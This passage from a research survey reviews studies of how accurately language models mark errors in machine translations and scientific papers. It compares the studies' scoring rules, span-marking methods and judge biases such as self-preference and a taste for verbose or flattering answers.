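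People did better on WMT25, perhaps because ESA annotators enter the score themselves. Under MQM, the score depends on how many faults an annotator marks, so two people with the same opinion of a translation can give it very different scores if one marks more small faults.

### Does reasoning help?

The main weakness of the Apple study is that the researchers turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for gpt-oss. Gemini, which ran with its default setting, had the best overlap scores on WMT23 and the web pages but did no better than the other models on WMT25. It also differs from them in too many ways to attribute its higher scores to reasoning.

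Reasoning models marked errors more accurately than ordinary ones in the weather and football reports, but the evidence for translation is less clear. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, tested DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and two smaller reasoning models on MQM data from 2024. Each model listed the errors in a translation by severity, and a formula turned the list into a score. In nearly half of the comparisons with ordinary models from the same families, the reasoning models did worse.

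The models also reasoned at length with little benefit, which Zhan and colleagues call overthinking. The typical amount of reasoning was about the same for translations that were easy or hard to judge, and QwQ wrote the most without being the best judge. The one exception was that, for translations people had rated very high or very low, the models reasoned longer when their scores matched the human ones. A separate problem was that the models found errors in translations that people had considered perfect.

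Zhan and colleagues then trained three of the models on 11,960 short examples made from human annotations. Each example contained only a list of errors by severity and the sum of the deductions. After training, the models wrote about 1/35 as much before answering, and QwQ's time to evaluate 1,000 English–German translations fell from 12 minutes to 40 seconds. Accuracy also rose, from 68.3 to 72.2 for QwQ and from 61.1 to 69.8 for the smallest model.

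The models evidently did not need long reasoning to reach these scores. Shortening it may not have caused the improvement, however, because the models had also learned from thousands of human judgments. Giving an ordinary model the same training would have shown how much of the gain came from those judgments. Even after training, minor errors were the largest source of disagreement between the models and people, as in the Apple study.

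The measure is also rather insensitive. It averages how well a judge ranks translation systems and how well it orders translations of the same passage. For English to Spanish, nearly every judge scored exactly 68.0 on the second part, as did BLEU, an old program that counts word sequences shared with a human translation. A judge would probably get this score by calling every pair a tie.

Other results are mixed. *TASER* (2025) reports that reasoning models beat ordinary ones on the same 2024 data. In *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (2025), more reasoning generally improved o3-mini's scores, but DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, did better than the reasoning model R1 on English to German. Burkert and colleagues found that reasoning reliably improved models' translations but had a smaller effect on how well they detected grammar errors, and made some models worse at detecting them.

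Reasoning therefore seems to help some models and not others. This evidence covers scores, rankings or verdicts on sentences rather than where a model marks problems, so we don't know how much the Apple results would improve with reasoning turned on.

### GPT-5.2 on translated test questions

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, July 2026) reported a much more favourable result for one model. Developers often test language models in other languages by machine-translating English test questions, and a bad translation can make a question unanswerable. The study tested whether models could find translation errors. A professional marked the errors in 225 questions and similar test items that DeepL had translated into nine European languages, 25 per language.

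GPT-5.2 had an average F1 of 0.55 with the professionals and a recall of 0.44, which together imply that roughly three-quarters of its marks matched one of theirs. The other programs had far lower F1 scores, with xCOMET at 0.28, Mistral Large at 0.23, GPT-4o mini at 0.15 and Llama 4 at 0.13.

The matching rule accounts for part of GPT-5.2's high score. Two marks match if their overlap is at least 80% of the shorter one, and each mark can match only once. In one German example, a person marked 60 characters, the other annotator marked 40, and the marks share 34. The overlap is 85% of the shorter mark, so this counts as a complete match, although the shorter mark misses almost half of the longer one. Under the partial credit that WMT later adopted, precision would be 0.85 and recall 0.57.

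This rule suits GPT-5.2 because a long mark that contains a person's short one gets full credit. GPT-5.2 made about three marks per item, typically 19 characters long, while the professionals made about six, typically 10 characters long.

Thellmann and colleagues also scored GPT-5.2 by counting shared characters, which lowered its F1 to 0.48. Giving half credit for the wrong severity, as WMT25 did, lowered it to 0.42. That is still more than twice what any model scored on WMT25 in the Apple study, so the scoring rule can't explain most of the difference between the two studies.

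This is partly because many of the errors in the test questions are obvious to anyone who compares them with the English. In a French version, a 14-year-old boy with a medical complaint becomes a female patient. A Romanian arithmetic problem changes pounds to kilograms without adjusting the prices, and in a Slovenian question two different answer options become identical.

xCOMET was scored on both tests, so its results give a rough idea of how much easier these texts were. Under similar rules, its F1 was 0.126 at WMT25 and 0.20 on the test questions. If GPT-5.2's 0.42 fell in the same proportion, it would score about 0.26 at WMT25, about twice the winning entry's score. This is only a rough guess, because the languages differed and xCOMET was given human translations at WMT25.

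The reference is the weakest part of the study. Only one professional marked each language, so there is no measure of agreement between humans, and a second professional might score above or below 0.55. GPT-5.2's score ranged from 0.34 in French to 0.78 in Slovenian. The Slovenian errors may have been plainer, or the Slovenian professional may have marked text much as GPT-5.2 did. The researchers also checked the professionals' marks against models' suggestions when they cleaned the data, which could have brought the two closer together.

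Another test of the marks was whether language models did worse on questions with a marked error. Models were 6.8 percentage points less likely to answer a question correctly if GPT-5.2 had marked an error in it, after allowing for whether the model being tested could answer it in English. But the drop was between 5.6 and 7.5 points for each of the four models that marked errors, including Llama 4, whose marks hardly agreed with the professionals'. A model can apparently identify troublesome translations without marking the right words.

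### Whether the two results conflict

The Apple study found that models locate translation errors much less accurately than people on WMT25, while Thellmann and colleagues found substantial agreement between GPT-5.2 and professionals. These findings are compatible because the studies had no model in common, and the weaker models in the Thellmann study had character scores of 0.14 to 0.28, about as low as those in the Apple study. The best explanation for the remaining gap is that GPT-5.2 is a better annotator, helped by a prompt with worked examples in several languages.

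*Beyond Prompts* supports this with a stronger human comparison. Its researchers, mostly at Yandex, had three professional linguists independently mark each of 600 translations from English to Russian. They scored the models and one linguist against each of the other two linguists' marks. Two marks matched if they shared any character, but each mark could match only once.

| Annotator | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
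| Three models' marks, merged by Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 |
| Third linguist | 45.5 |
| Qwen 235B | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.6 |

GPT-5.2 matched the third linguist, and three newer models scored slightly higher. The open models did worse, which suggests that the Apple study's choice of models lowered its results. The comparison doesn't include the newest models, but it shows that some models can mark translation errors about as consistently as a professional, at least in one well-resourced language pair. That consistency is modest, since the third linguist found fewer than half of the errors that another linguist had marked.

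The prompt made a large difference. GPT-5.2 scored 27.0 with one widely used prompt and its standard examples, and about 46 with a short description of the task and two examples that several linguists had agreed on. Using examples from WMT25 annotations was worse than using none. Almaghout and colleagues' finding that examples didn't help may therefore depend on which ones they tried.

The WMT25 annotations also missed most of the errors that the linguists found. When the Yandex team scored WMT's annotators against the linguists, the annotators had 62% precision but only 12% recall. They spent about 68 seconds on a passage, while the linguists spent about 14 minutes. A model that finds the errors a careful linguist would find must therefore look inaccurate when scored against the WMT25 annotations.

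On WMT25 English to Italian, GPT-5.4 found 60% of the errors in the reference annotation, while a second human annotator found 26%. But only 12% of GPT-5.4's marks were in the reference, so its F1 was 19.4%, slightly below the second annotator's 22.6%. A linguist would have to reread the other 88% to find out how many are real errors.

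## Finding mistakes in scientific papers

Scientific papers can help separate two explanations for the models' low scores, because a gap in a proof is a matter of fact, while linguists can reasonably disagree about whether a phrase is clumsy. If models do badly mainly because quality is a matter of taste, they should do much better at finding an error that a paper's own authors have admitted or that researchers have planted. If they still miss it, the more likely reason is that they struggle to search a long and difficult text.

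### Errors that authors admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark of errors in scientific papers. Some come from papers that authors withdrew from the preprint site arXiv with notes explaining why, and others from PubPeer, a website where readers anonymously report flaws in published research. GPT-4o selected the comments that pointed to a specific place and that a reader could check from the paper alone. The researchers kept a PubPeer complaint only if an author had acknowledged the mistake in a reply, and annotators confirmed that each error was still visible in the paper.

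This left 83 papers with 91 errors, of which 32 led to a retraction and 59 to a correction. Faulty equations or proofs account for 37 of the errors, duplicated or manipulated images for 27, and data that don't match between text, tables and figures for 18. The papers average about 13,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 18 images.

Each model received a whole paper and had to list every error it found, with a description and a location, such as an equation or a section. A flag counted as correct only if the location matched and GPT-4.1 judged that the model had described the same error, so a model got no credit for marking the right place for the wrong reason. Son and colleagues ran ten models eight times each. These are five of them:

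| Model | Recall | Precision | Errors found in at least one of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 3.1% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 6.0% | 3.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

o3 was much better at mathematics than these averages suggest. In four attempts it found 63% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, although GPT-4.1 found 44% of those. Part of o3's low overall score therefore comes from a weakness in comparing pictures, which has little to do with judging text.

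### Real errors missing from the answer key

o3's precision of 6.1% corresponds to roughly 300 flags, of which fewer than 20 matched a listed error. Son and colleagues counted all the others as false. But SPOT lists only errors that authors had publicly admitted, about 1.1 per paper. If a paper has five real mistakes and the key lists one, a checker that finds all five and nothing else gets a precision of 20%.

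*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem with its collection of 100 mathematics papers, which lists 109 errors that their authors later corrected. The papers may contain other errors that aren't listed, so it describes its count of false alarms as an upper bound.

To check whether flags that weren't in SPOT's answer key were real mistakes, experts read what o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had flagged in a few withdrawn papers on mathematics and materials science. They found only one that was, a surface area in square centimetres that should have been in square metres. Other flags came from misreadings. For example, o3 reported a contradiction between two concentrations of an acid, but one was the concentration before mixing and the other after. In one mathematics paper, both models flagged only the section that the real gap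 did not affect.

For these early 2025 models, the incomplete key probably explains little of the low precision. It would have mattered much more for the GPT-5 checker in *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025). One copy of GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers, and another discarded the flags it considered false. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper.

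The researchers then took 60 papers in which the checker had reported at least one substantive mistake, meaning one that could change a result or seriously mislead a reader. They judged all 316 flags in those papers themselves:

| Verdict | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real and substantive | 86 | 27% |
| Real but minor | 177 | 56% |
| Not a mistake | 53 | 17% |

Precision was 83%. If an answer key had listed one mistake per paper, the same flags would have had a precision of at most 19% (60/316).

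Some of the confirmed mistakes were serious. One flag led a reviewer to construct a counterexample to a published theorem. A more typical mistake was an inconsistency in a paper that gave 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. The false alarms mostly came from unusual notation or from software that misread the PDF, in one case by dropping a square-root sign.

The reviewers had built the checker, so they may have judged it generously. They also chose papers in which it had flagged a substantive mistake, so the table overstates how many such mistakes an ordinary author would see. In the full collection, the checker reported a substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue, so most authors would receive a short list of small corrections.

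Reviewing the checker's flags doesn't show which errors it missed, so Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them.

### Planted errors that survived a filter

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted errors on a larger scale. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 read papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, list each paper's main claims, and rewrite passages to undermine one of those claims. They discarded an error if the model that wrote it rated it too easy to find, or if a fresh copy of that model could find it. The benchmark has 713 altered papers with one planted error each. The researchers checked 118 errors by hand and judged 110 valid.

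Five models read the altered papers and returned up to ten passages each, with the most serious error first. A passage counted as correct if its wording was similar enough to that of a passage the error affected, or if a model judge matched the two. To stop models from quoting whole pages, the researchers limited each passage to the length of the longest correct one. They scored only the error's location, so a model could succeed without understanding what was wrong.

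| Model | Correct in first passage | Correct in first 3 | Correct in first 10 | Typical number of passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4 or 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek lead in the ten-passage column partly because they returned about twice as many passages as the other models. With three passages each, all five models score within seven points of one another.

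The filter also makes every score lower than it would be on an ordinary set of planted errors. In the filter's last stage, GPT-5 found 726 (53%) of the 1,358 remaining errors it had written, and Gemini found 47% of its own. Only the errors they missed could enter the benchmark, so GPT-5's score of 39% there doesn't mean that it misses 61% of all serious errors. The last stage was easier than the benchmark, though, because the models were told that an error had been planted and had the paper's source file.

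### Newer models

Models from 2026 find most planted errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues planted false claims, faulty reasoning, flawed experiments and small mathematical changes in papers from eight fields. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. For ten psychology papers, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, made 100 errors, some of them by deleting information. All three studies tested GPT-5.5 alone and at least one system designed for reviewing papers:

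| Papers | GPT-5.5 alone | Best reviewing system |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fields (Nguyen and colleagues) | 60% | 72% |
| Astrophysics (Zubeldia and colleagues) | 61% | 71% |
| Machine learning (Zubeldia and colleagues) | 81% | 77% |
| Psychology (Litvak) | 71% | 57% |

Models wrote many of the planted errors, and they may be better at finding the kinds of error that models tend to invent. Some of the errors were also doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of theirs and judged 33 clearly valid.

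Different models missed different errors. Six models together caught 83% of the errors in the eight-field test, and all the systems in Litvak's test together caught 93 of 100. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. For instance, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Models had the same difficulty with facts missing from medical notes.

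Detailed instructions helped models find many more errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the astrophysics errors when Zubeldia and colleagues asked it in one sentence for a referee report, and 37% when they gave it 978 lines of instructions. Claude Opus 4.7, which could run code, went from 29% to 61%. With the short request it read each paper and replied, but with the long one it also wrote 21 scripts to check calculations. Models therefore miss some errors that they could find if told what to check.

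The same study counted false alarms on copies without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false, but flags for mathematical errors were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Models and software made nearly all of these judgments, so the results carry less weight than an expert's assessment.

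*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems on 29 of SPOT's errors in equations and proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 in one attempt. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which uses the same model but divides each paper into parts and uses more computing on the difficult parts, found 26.

They compare these results, 55% and 90%, with the 21% from the original study. That comparison exaggerates the progress, because the 21% was o3's recall on every kind of error, including the duplicated images. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 63% in four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, though one of them checked its decisions, and they don't report how many flags were false. Still, finding 26 of 29 errors is a strong result, since the papers' authors and, in some cases, peer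 reviewers had missed them.

PAT's advantage over a single attempt suggests that length is part of the difficulty, and Barkallah and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They had a model rewrite each proof as a series of short steps, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then check every step separately. On solutions to competition problems, this method and reading the whole proof each found around 90% of the errors. On research papers, which are longer and harder, checking step by step found significantly more errors than reading the whole proof. A model can evidently recognise some errors in a short passage that it overlooks in a full paper, although checking step by step also uses more computation.

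### What authors made of the flags

Google offered PAT to authors before the submission deadlines of two 2026 conferences, ICML and STOC (a leading conference in theoretical computer science). It reviewed more than 4,700 papers, using an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Authors then answered a survey:

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 authors) | ICML (733 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| PAT found a significant theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 12% | 35% |
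| The feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 56% | 65% |
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92% |

More than a third of the authors who answered the survey didn't consider the feedback mostly factual, yet nearly all wanted to use PAT again. This makes sense if an author can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, while a real error could invalidate the paper. One author reported that PAT caught a simple bug that had gone unnoticed for months, and that fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages. But the survey received only about one response for every five or six papers reviewed, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to answer. It also doesn't show what share of individual flags were right.

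Votes on individual comments are available for OpenAIReview, the system that did best in Nguyen and colleagues' test. They put a version that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 on a public website, where it produced 27,587 comments on about 1,100 papers. Users voted on 690 of these, liking 407 and disliking 283. A model judge then sorted the disliked comments by the probable reason:

| Probable reason for the dislike | Comments |
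|---|---|
| The comment was wrong | 109 |
| The system had misread the file | 18 |
| The point was trivial | 49 |
| The comment demanded unreasonable detail | 43 |
| The point was correct, but the author dismissed it | 63 |
| Unclear | 1 |

Of the comments that users voted on, 18% were wrong or came from misread files, close to the 17% rate of false flags in the GPT-5 study. Another 13% were trivial or asked for too much. But users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, and they may have liked some that were wrong or trivial.

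### What a checkable fault settles

Experts can largely settle whether a checkable fault is real by finding a counterexample or doing a calculation, even if nobody had noticed the fault before. A model can therefore be proved right without matching one person's marks. Models do much better on these faults than on slop or style, so taste, or at least the lack of a firm answer key, explains a good part of their low scores on those tasks.

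Finding errors in papers is still hard. GPT-5.5 on its own missed between a fifth and two-fifths of the planted errors, and there were some omissions that no system detected. Newer models have come out since these tests and may miss fewer.

People must still decide which real faults matter. In the GPT-5 study, the checker's judgment of whether a confirmed mistake was substantive differed from the experts' in 38 of 263 cases. Their agreement (a kappa of about 0.66) was far higher than the copy-editors' agreement on slop, but the experts had read the checker's explanations first. The experts also sometimes disagreed with one another.

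Much of peer review involves judgments that no calculation can settle, such as whether an idea is new enough to publish, rather than checkable errors. Nguyen and colleagues compared human reviews of 70 papers with comments from three AI systems. People wrote 39% of all the comments, but 80% of those on novelty and other questions about the paper as a whole.

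## Failures that recur across kinds of text

A model can notice a fault, whether of fact or of taste, and still fail to mark the right words.

### Pointing at the right words

Language models process text as tokens and learn only indirectly how many characters each token contains, so when they give an error's position, they are partly guessing. In the Apple translation study, at least 80% of the positions they gave were wrong. If the models had given only positions, they would have seemed to find almost no errors. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) still uses a prompt that requires positions, counted in words, so its span scores may partly measure how well models count.

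Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, compared the main ways for a model to mark a span:

- **Position numbers.** The model returns the start and end of each span, counted in characters.
- **Position numbers in a numbered text.** A program first inserts the character position before every word, so the model can copy a number instead of counting.
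- **Quoted text.** The model returns the faulty words, and a program searches the text for them. In one version, the model also states which occurrence it means (first, second and so on).
- **Tags in a copy.** The model writes out the whole text again and puts a tag before and after each span.
- **Constrained quotation.** The model quotes the words, but a program restricts what it can write. The first token of the quotation must occur in the text, and each later token must either continue the text from that point or end the quotation.

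Each method can fail differently. In a Czech translation, the position numbers Gemma 4 gave selected "tadla budete l", which starts and ends mid-word. When the text was numbered, Gemma 4 marked two whole words.

A search for the model's quotation fails if the model tidied the text while quoting it. In one dataset, the name of a French town appears as "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen. Llama 3.3 quoted it as "Saint-Gaudens", so the search found nothing. This is a particular problem when looking for faults, because the model may correct a misspelled word while quoting it.

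Constrained quotation prevents such misquotations, but it requires control over which token the model writes next, so Semin and colleagues could not use it with GPT-5 mini.

They tested the methods on four tasks. The models had to mark names of people, organisations and places, grammatical errors in texts by learners of English, and errors in translations from the 2024 WMT contest. The fourth task was artificial: finding a pattern in about 100 random words, for example every word followed by "dry" unless "house" came before it. The table gives strict F1 in per cent, with GPT-5 mini first and the much smaller Qwen3-8B second, both without the option that forces a fixed output format:

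| Method | Names | Grammar errors | Translation errors | Word patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position numbers | 38 / 19 | 8 / 10 | 8 / 8 | 49 / 34 |
| Position numbers, numbered text | 79 / 34 | 27 / 11 | 11 / 8 | 83 / 45 |
| Quoted text | 79 / 74 | 22 / 12 | 12 / 11 | 48 / 43 |
| Quoted text with occurrence | 80 / 73 | 27 / 15 | 12 / 12 | 76 / 70 |
| Tags in a copy | 74 / 73 | 37 / 27 | 12 / 10 | 73 / 40 |
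| Constrained quotation | – / 73 | – / 17 | – / 11 | – / 40 |

Bare position numbers were the worst method almost everywhere. Tags were the most consistent and were clearly the best on grammar. The learners' texts had about 14 errors each, averaging four characters, and words that short tend to recur. A program that searches for a quoted "the" may find the wrong one. With tags, the surrounding copied text shows roughly where the error is, so the program can pick the nearest match.

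However, tagging a long text takes a lot of output because the model has to write out the whole text again. According to Semin and colleagues' formulas, marking ten 50-character passages in a 5,000-character article takes about 5,300 characters of output with tags and 800 with quotations.

The choice of method made little difference on translation errors. GPT-5 mini's F1 was 8% with the worst method and 12% with the best. Gemma 4 reached 95% on the word patterns but only about 14% on the translations. Since it can mark a well-defined target accurately, most of its loss on translation must come from failing to find the errors or from annotators disagreeing about them.

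Results with reasoning turned on support the same conclusion. When Qwen3-8B marked names using only position numbers, reasoning raised its F1 from 19% to 70%, and in some cases the model worked out positions by listing the characters one by one. Its F1 on translation errors with the same method stayed at 8%. Marking locations more accurately recovers faults that a model already detects, but it doesn't help the model detect more.

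### When a phrase occurs twice

When a phrase appears twice in a text, a quotation alone doesn't show which occurrence the model flagged. Almaghout and colleagues always took the first match. That is a reasonable guess for a mistranslated clause, which seldom recurs, but a bad one for repetition. If a phone report praises "the long-lasting battery" in its second sentence and again in its fifth, the fault is in the fifth. Taking the first match would mark the second sentence instead, so a model that correctly quoted the phrase would score zero for that fault.

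When phrases recur, asking the model which occurrence it means helps. On the word patterns, this raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 48% to 76% and Llama 3.3's from 49% to 87%. The model still has to count, but only to two or three. On names and translation errors, where most marked phrases occur once, it made hardly any difference. Google's WMT25 entry instead added neighbouring words until the quotation was unique, which requires no counting.

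### Assessing a fault that is already marked

Models look much better when they don't have to find the errors themselves. In *METC*, Matiddi, Drobot and Omelianchuk (2026) tested programs that name the type of error behind each grammar correction. The researchers work at Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were given the original sentence, the corrected sentence, one edit and a description such as "Problem with subject-verb agreement". They rated both the marked span and the description as good, acceptable or bad. For samples in English and German, two professional annotators rated each edit in the same way.

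The models gave the descriptions the same rating as a person did 62% to 71% of the time. Pairs of people gave the same rating 65% of the time in English and 64% in German. Matiddi and colleagues conclude that model judges are efficient for broad comparisons, but that people should judge the close ones.

Even on this easy task, matching human agreement doesn't show that a model can tell a good description from a bad one. In English, people rated about 70% of the descriptions good, 22% acceptable and 8% bad. Two people guessing at those rates would agree 0.70² + 0.22² + 0.08² = 54% of the time, so agreement of 65% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.23. A judge that called every description good would have matched people about 70% of the time in English and 76% in German, while the models' best result was 71%.

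The judges also disagreed about what counts as a correct description. One German correction changes "Man" to "Mann", and one program described it as a pronoun corrected to a noun. Gemini accepted this description, which is literally accurate, but GPT-5.4 treated the error as a misspelling.

More importantly, these judges never had to find errors themselves. They could see the correction, so they knew the sentence had an error and where it was. They rated only the edits a program had proposed, so an error the program missed could not count against the program or the judge.

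A model that searches a text has far more ways to go wrong. A 1,000-word article contains about 500,000 continuous spans, and nearly all are fine. Even a low false-alarm rate can therefore produce more wrong flags than right ones, as with rare bad summaries. A model that reads the whole text at once may also miss a bad sentence because it never examined it.

Like the models, people can miss problems that they would accept if someone else pointed them out. Kasner and colleagues accepted about half of the models' marks they reread, although human annotators had often not marked the same passages.

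It therefore makes sense to have a second model check the first one's marks, as the GPT-5 checker for scientific papers did. But this check can only remove false alarms, not find faults the first model missed, and many of the models in these tests had lower recall than precision.

### Length, jargon and vagueness

A model might also overlook bad writing because it tends to prefer the features that make writing bad. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate that feature. For example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then rewrote each exaggerated answer into a plain one, so that both answers in each pair had been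 rewritten. Three people chose the better answer in each pair, and the majority decided.

The four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on 39% of the pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. Three general models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

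The models chose the answer formatted with a list in up to 90% of pairs. However, this preference does not by itself show bias, because people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs.

The training data seems to be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 human choices used to train the reward models, when only one answer had a list, people picked it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they picked it 54.4% of the time. Training apparently turned some of these weak tendencies into strong ones in the models. Across the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

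Extra training on pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the worse one reduced disagreement with people from 39% to 33%. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (23 points) and jargon (17 points), but only 3 points for length. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and flattery, because the training overcorrected preferences that had not been too strong.

The copy-editors' list of slop faults includes vagueness, wordiness and needless jargon. The experiment tested choices between whole answers, so it doesn't show that models miss slop because they prefer it. A model may behave differently when its instructions call wordiness a fault. In the slop study, o3-mini gave low information density as a reason more often than the editors did. It complained about padding too often or in the wrong places.

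Surface features can also make a judge look better than it is by helping it match human labels. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested judges that ignored the quality they were supposed to assess, and these judges still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections.

### Preference for a model's own text

Researchers have often reported that models favour their own writing, which would matter a great deal for detecting slop. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a task fairly close to marking faults. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria, such as whether a text contained no commas, and a program could check each verdict.

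They divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 means the judge favoured itself. On instructions like the one about commas, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On computer code, most judges favoured themselves, and GPT-5's ratio was 20.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a judge can have a high ratio and still be accurate overall. A model that misinterprets a programming problem will probably write faulty code and then, for the same reason, judge that code correct. Pombal and colleagues report that some self-preference remains after they control for difficulty.

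On medical advice, where many criteria are subjective, self-preference shifted models' overall scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges. Some models, including Llama 4 Maverick, were stricter with their own answers than with others'. The bias was stronger for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe a merit, so models may have particular trouble finding faults in their own text. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced but did not remove the bias on the comma-type instructions.

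Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most of the effect earlier studies attributed to self-preference had another cause. Those studies counted how often a judge voted for its own answer when the other answer was better. But a judge that can't answer a question well may also be bad at recognising the better answer, whoever wrote it. So they replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured how often the judge voted for that one.

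When Llama 3.1 8B had produced the worse of two translations, it gave its own version an average probability of 42.4%, compared with 39.3% for an equally inferior translation by another model. Only the difference of 3.1 points can come from a preference for its own work. Over 37,448 comparisons, about 10% of the self-preference found in the earlier designs remained after this correction. Self-preference remained larger for some of the bigger models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which showed a difference of 23 points on one set of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models in this test are old, and all the judgments were choices between two answers.

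The remaining bias may have more to do with familiar wording than with authorship. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that models score translations higher when the text has their own typical patterns. The effect was strongest in languages with little training data, where a model relies on a narrow range of phrases. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of the answers and the judge's training data also affect the bias.

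If judges prefer predictable text, they should give generic prose high scores, because a language model can easily predict it. That would help explain why some judges prefer AI prose to human prose, but none of these studies tests this on slop.

These studies also do not show that any of these preferences affects which spans a model marks. The evidence on length, jargon, vagueness and flattery comes from scores and pairwise choices. The evidence on self-preference comes from scores, pairwise choices and yes-or-no verdicts. Pombal and colleagues found that pairwise choice produced much more bias than the other formats, so the results may not carry over to span annotation. A simple, direct test would be to plant the same errors in reports by several models and see whether each model misses more of them in its own reports.

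### Whether the same spans come back

A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two runs with the same prompt can give different answers. Scores often differ only slightly between runs. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model rated 1,000 texts twice, and the two sets of ratings had an alpha of 0.99. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark, had GPT-4o mini repeat its verdicts ten times. The averages varied little, but the variation was about as large as the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

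A model's single verdict is less stable than an average of several. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated each question 50 times and found that forcing a choice between two answers creates apparent differences where none exist. Taking a majority vote helped, but votes beyond about 20 added little.

Category labels can vary more between runs. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), models labeled distorted patterns of thinking in short texts five times. Depending on the prompt, agreement between runs (multi-rater kappa) was 0.78 for GPT-4 at a low temperature and 0.52 to 0.54 for GPT-4o at a higher one. Both models are now out of date.

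There is little evidence on whether models mark the same spans each time they are run. Semin and colleagues ran each of their open models five times, and F1 on translation errors typically varied by only half a percentage point. But F1 can be stable even when the marked spans change. If a text has ten errors, a model could find the first three in one run and three others in the next, and recall would be 0.30 both times.

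The test on errors in scientific papers suggests that something like this happens. OpenAI's o3 found 21% of the errors in an average attempt and 38% in at least one of four attempts. If it had found the same errors every time, the second figure would also be 21%. If every error had had the same independent chance of being found in each attempt, it would be about 61%. The actual figure is in between, so o3 found some errors regularly and others only occasionally. A single run therefore understates what a model can find, though combining several runs also combines their false alarms.

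Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, directly compared how consistently models position and label spans, though the spans weren't faults. Claude Opus 4.8, a Gemini Pro model and Qwen 3.8 Max each segmented three Sumerian myths ten times and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "return". Shvets measured agreement between runs of the same model with kappa, which ranged from 0.50 to 0.85 for the labels, so even recent reasoning models' labels vary between runs. The boundaries were more stable than the labels for some models and myths and less stable for others.

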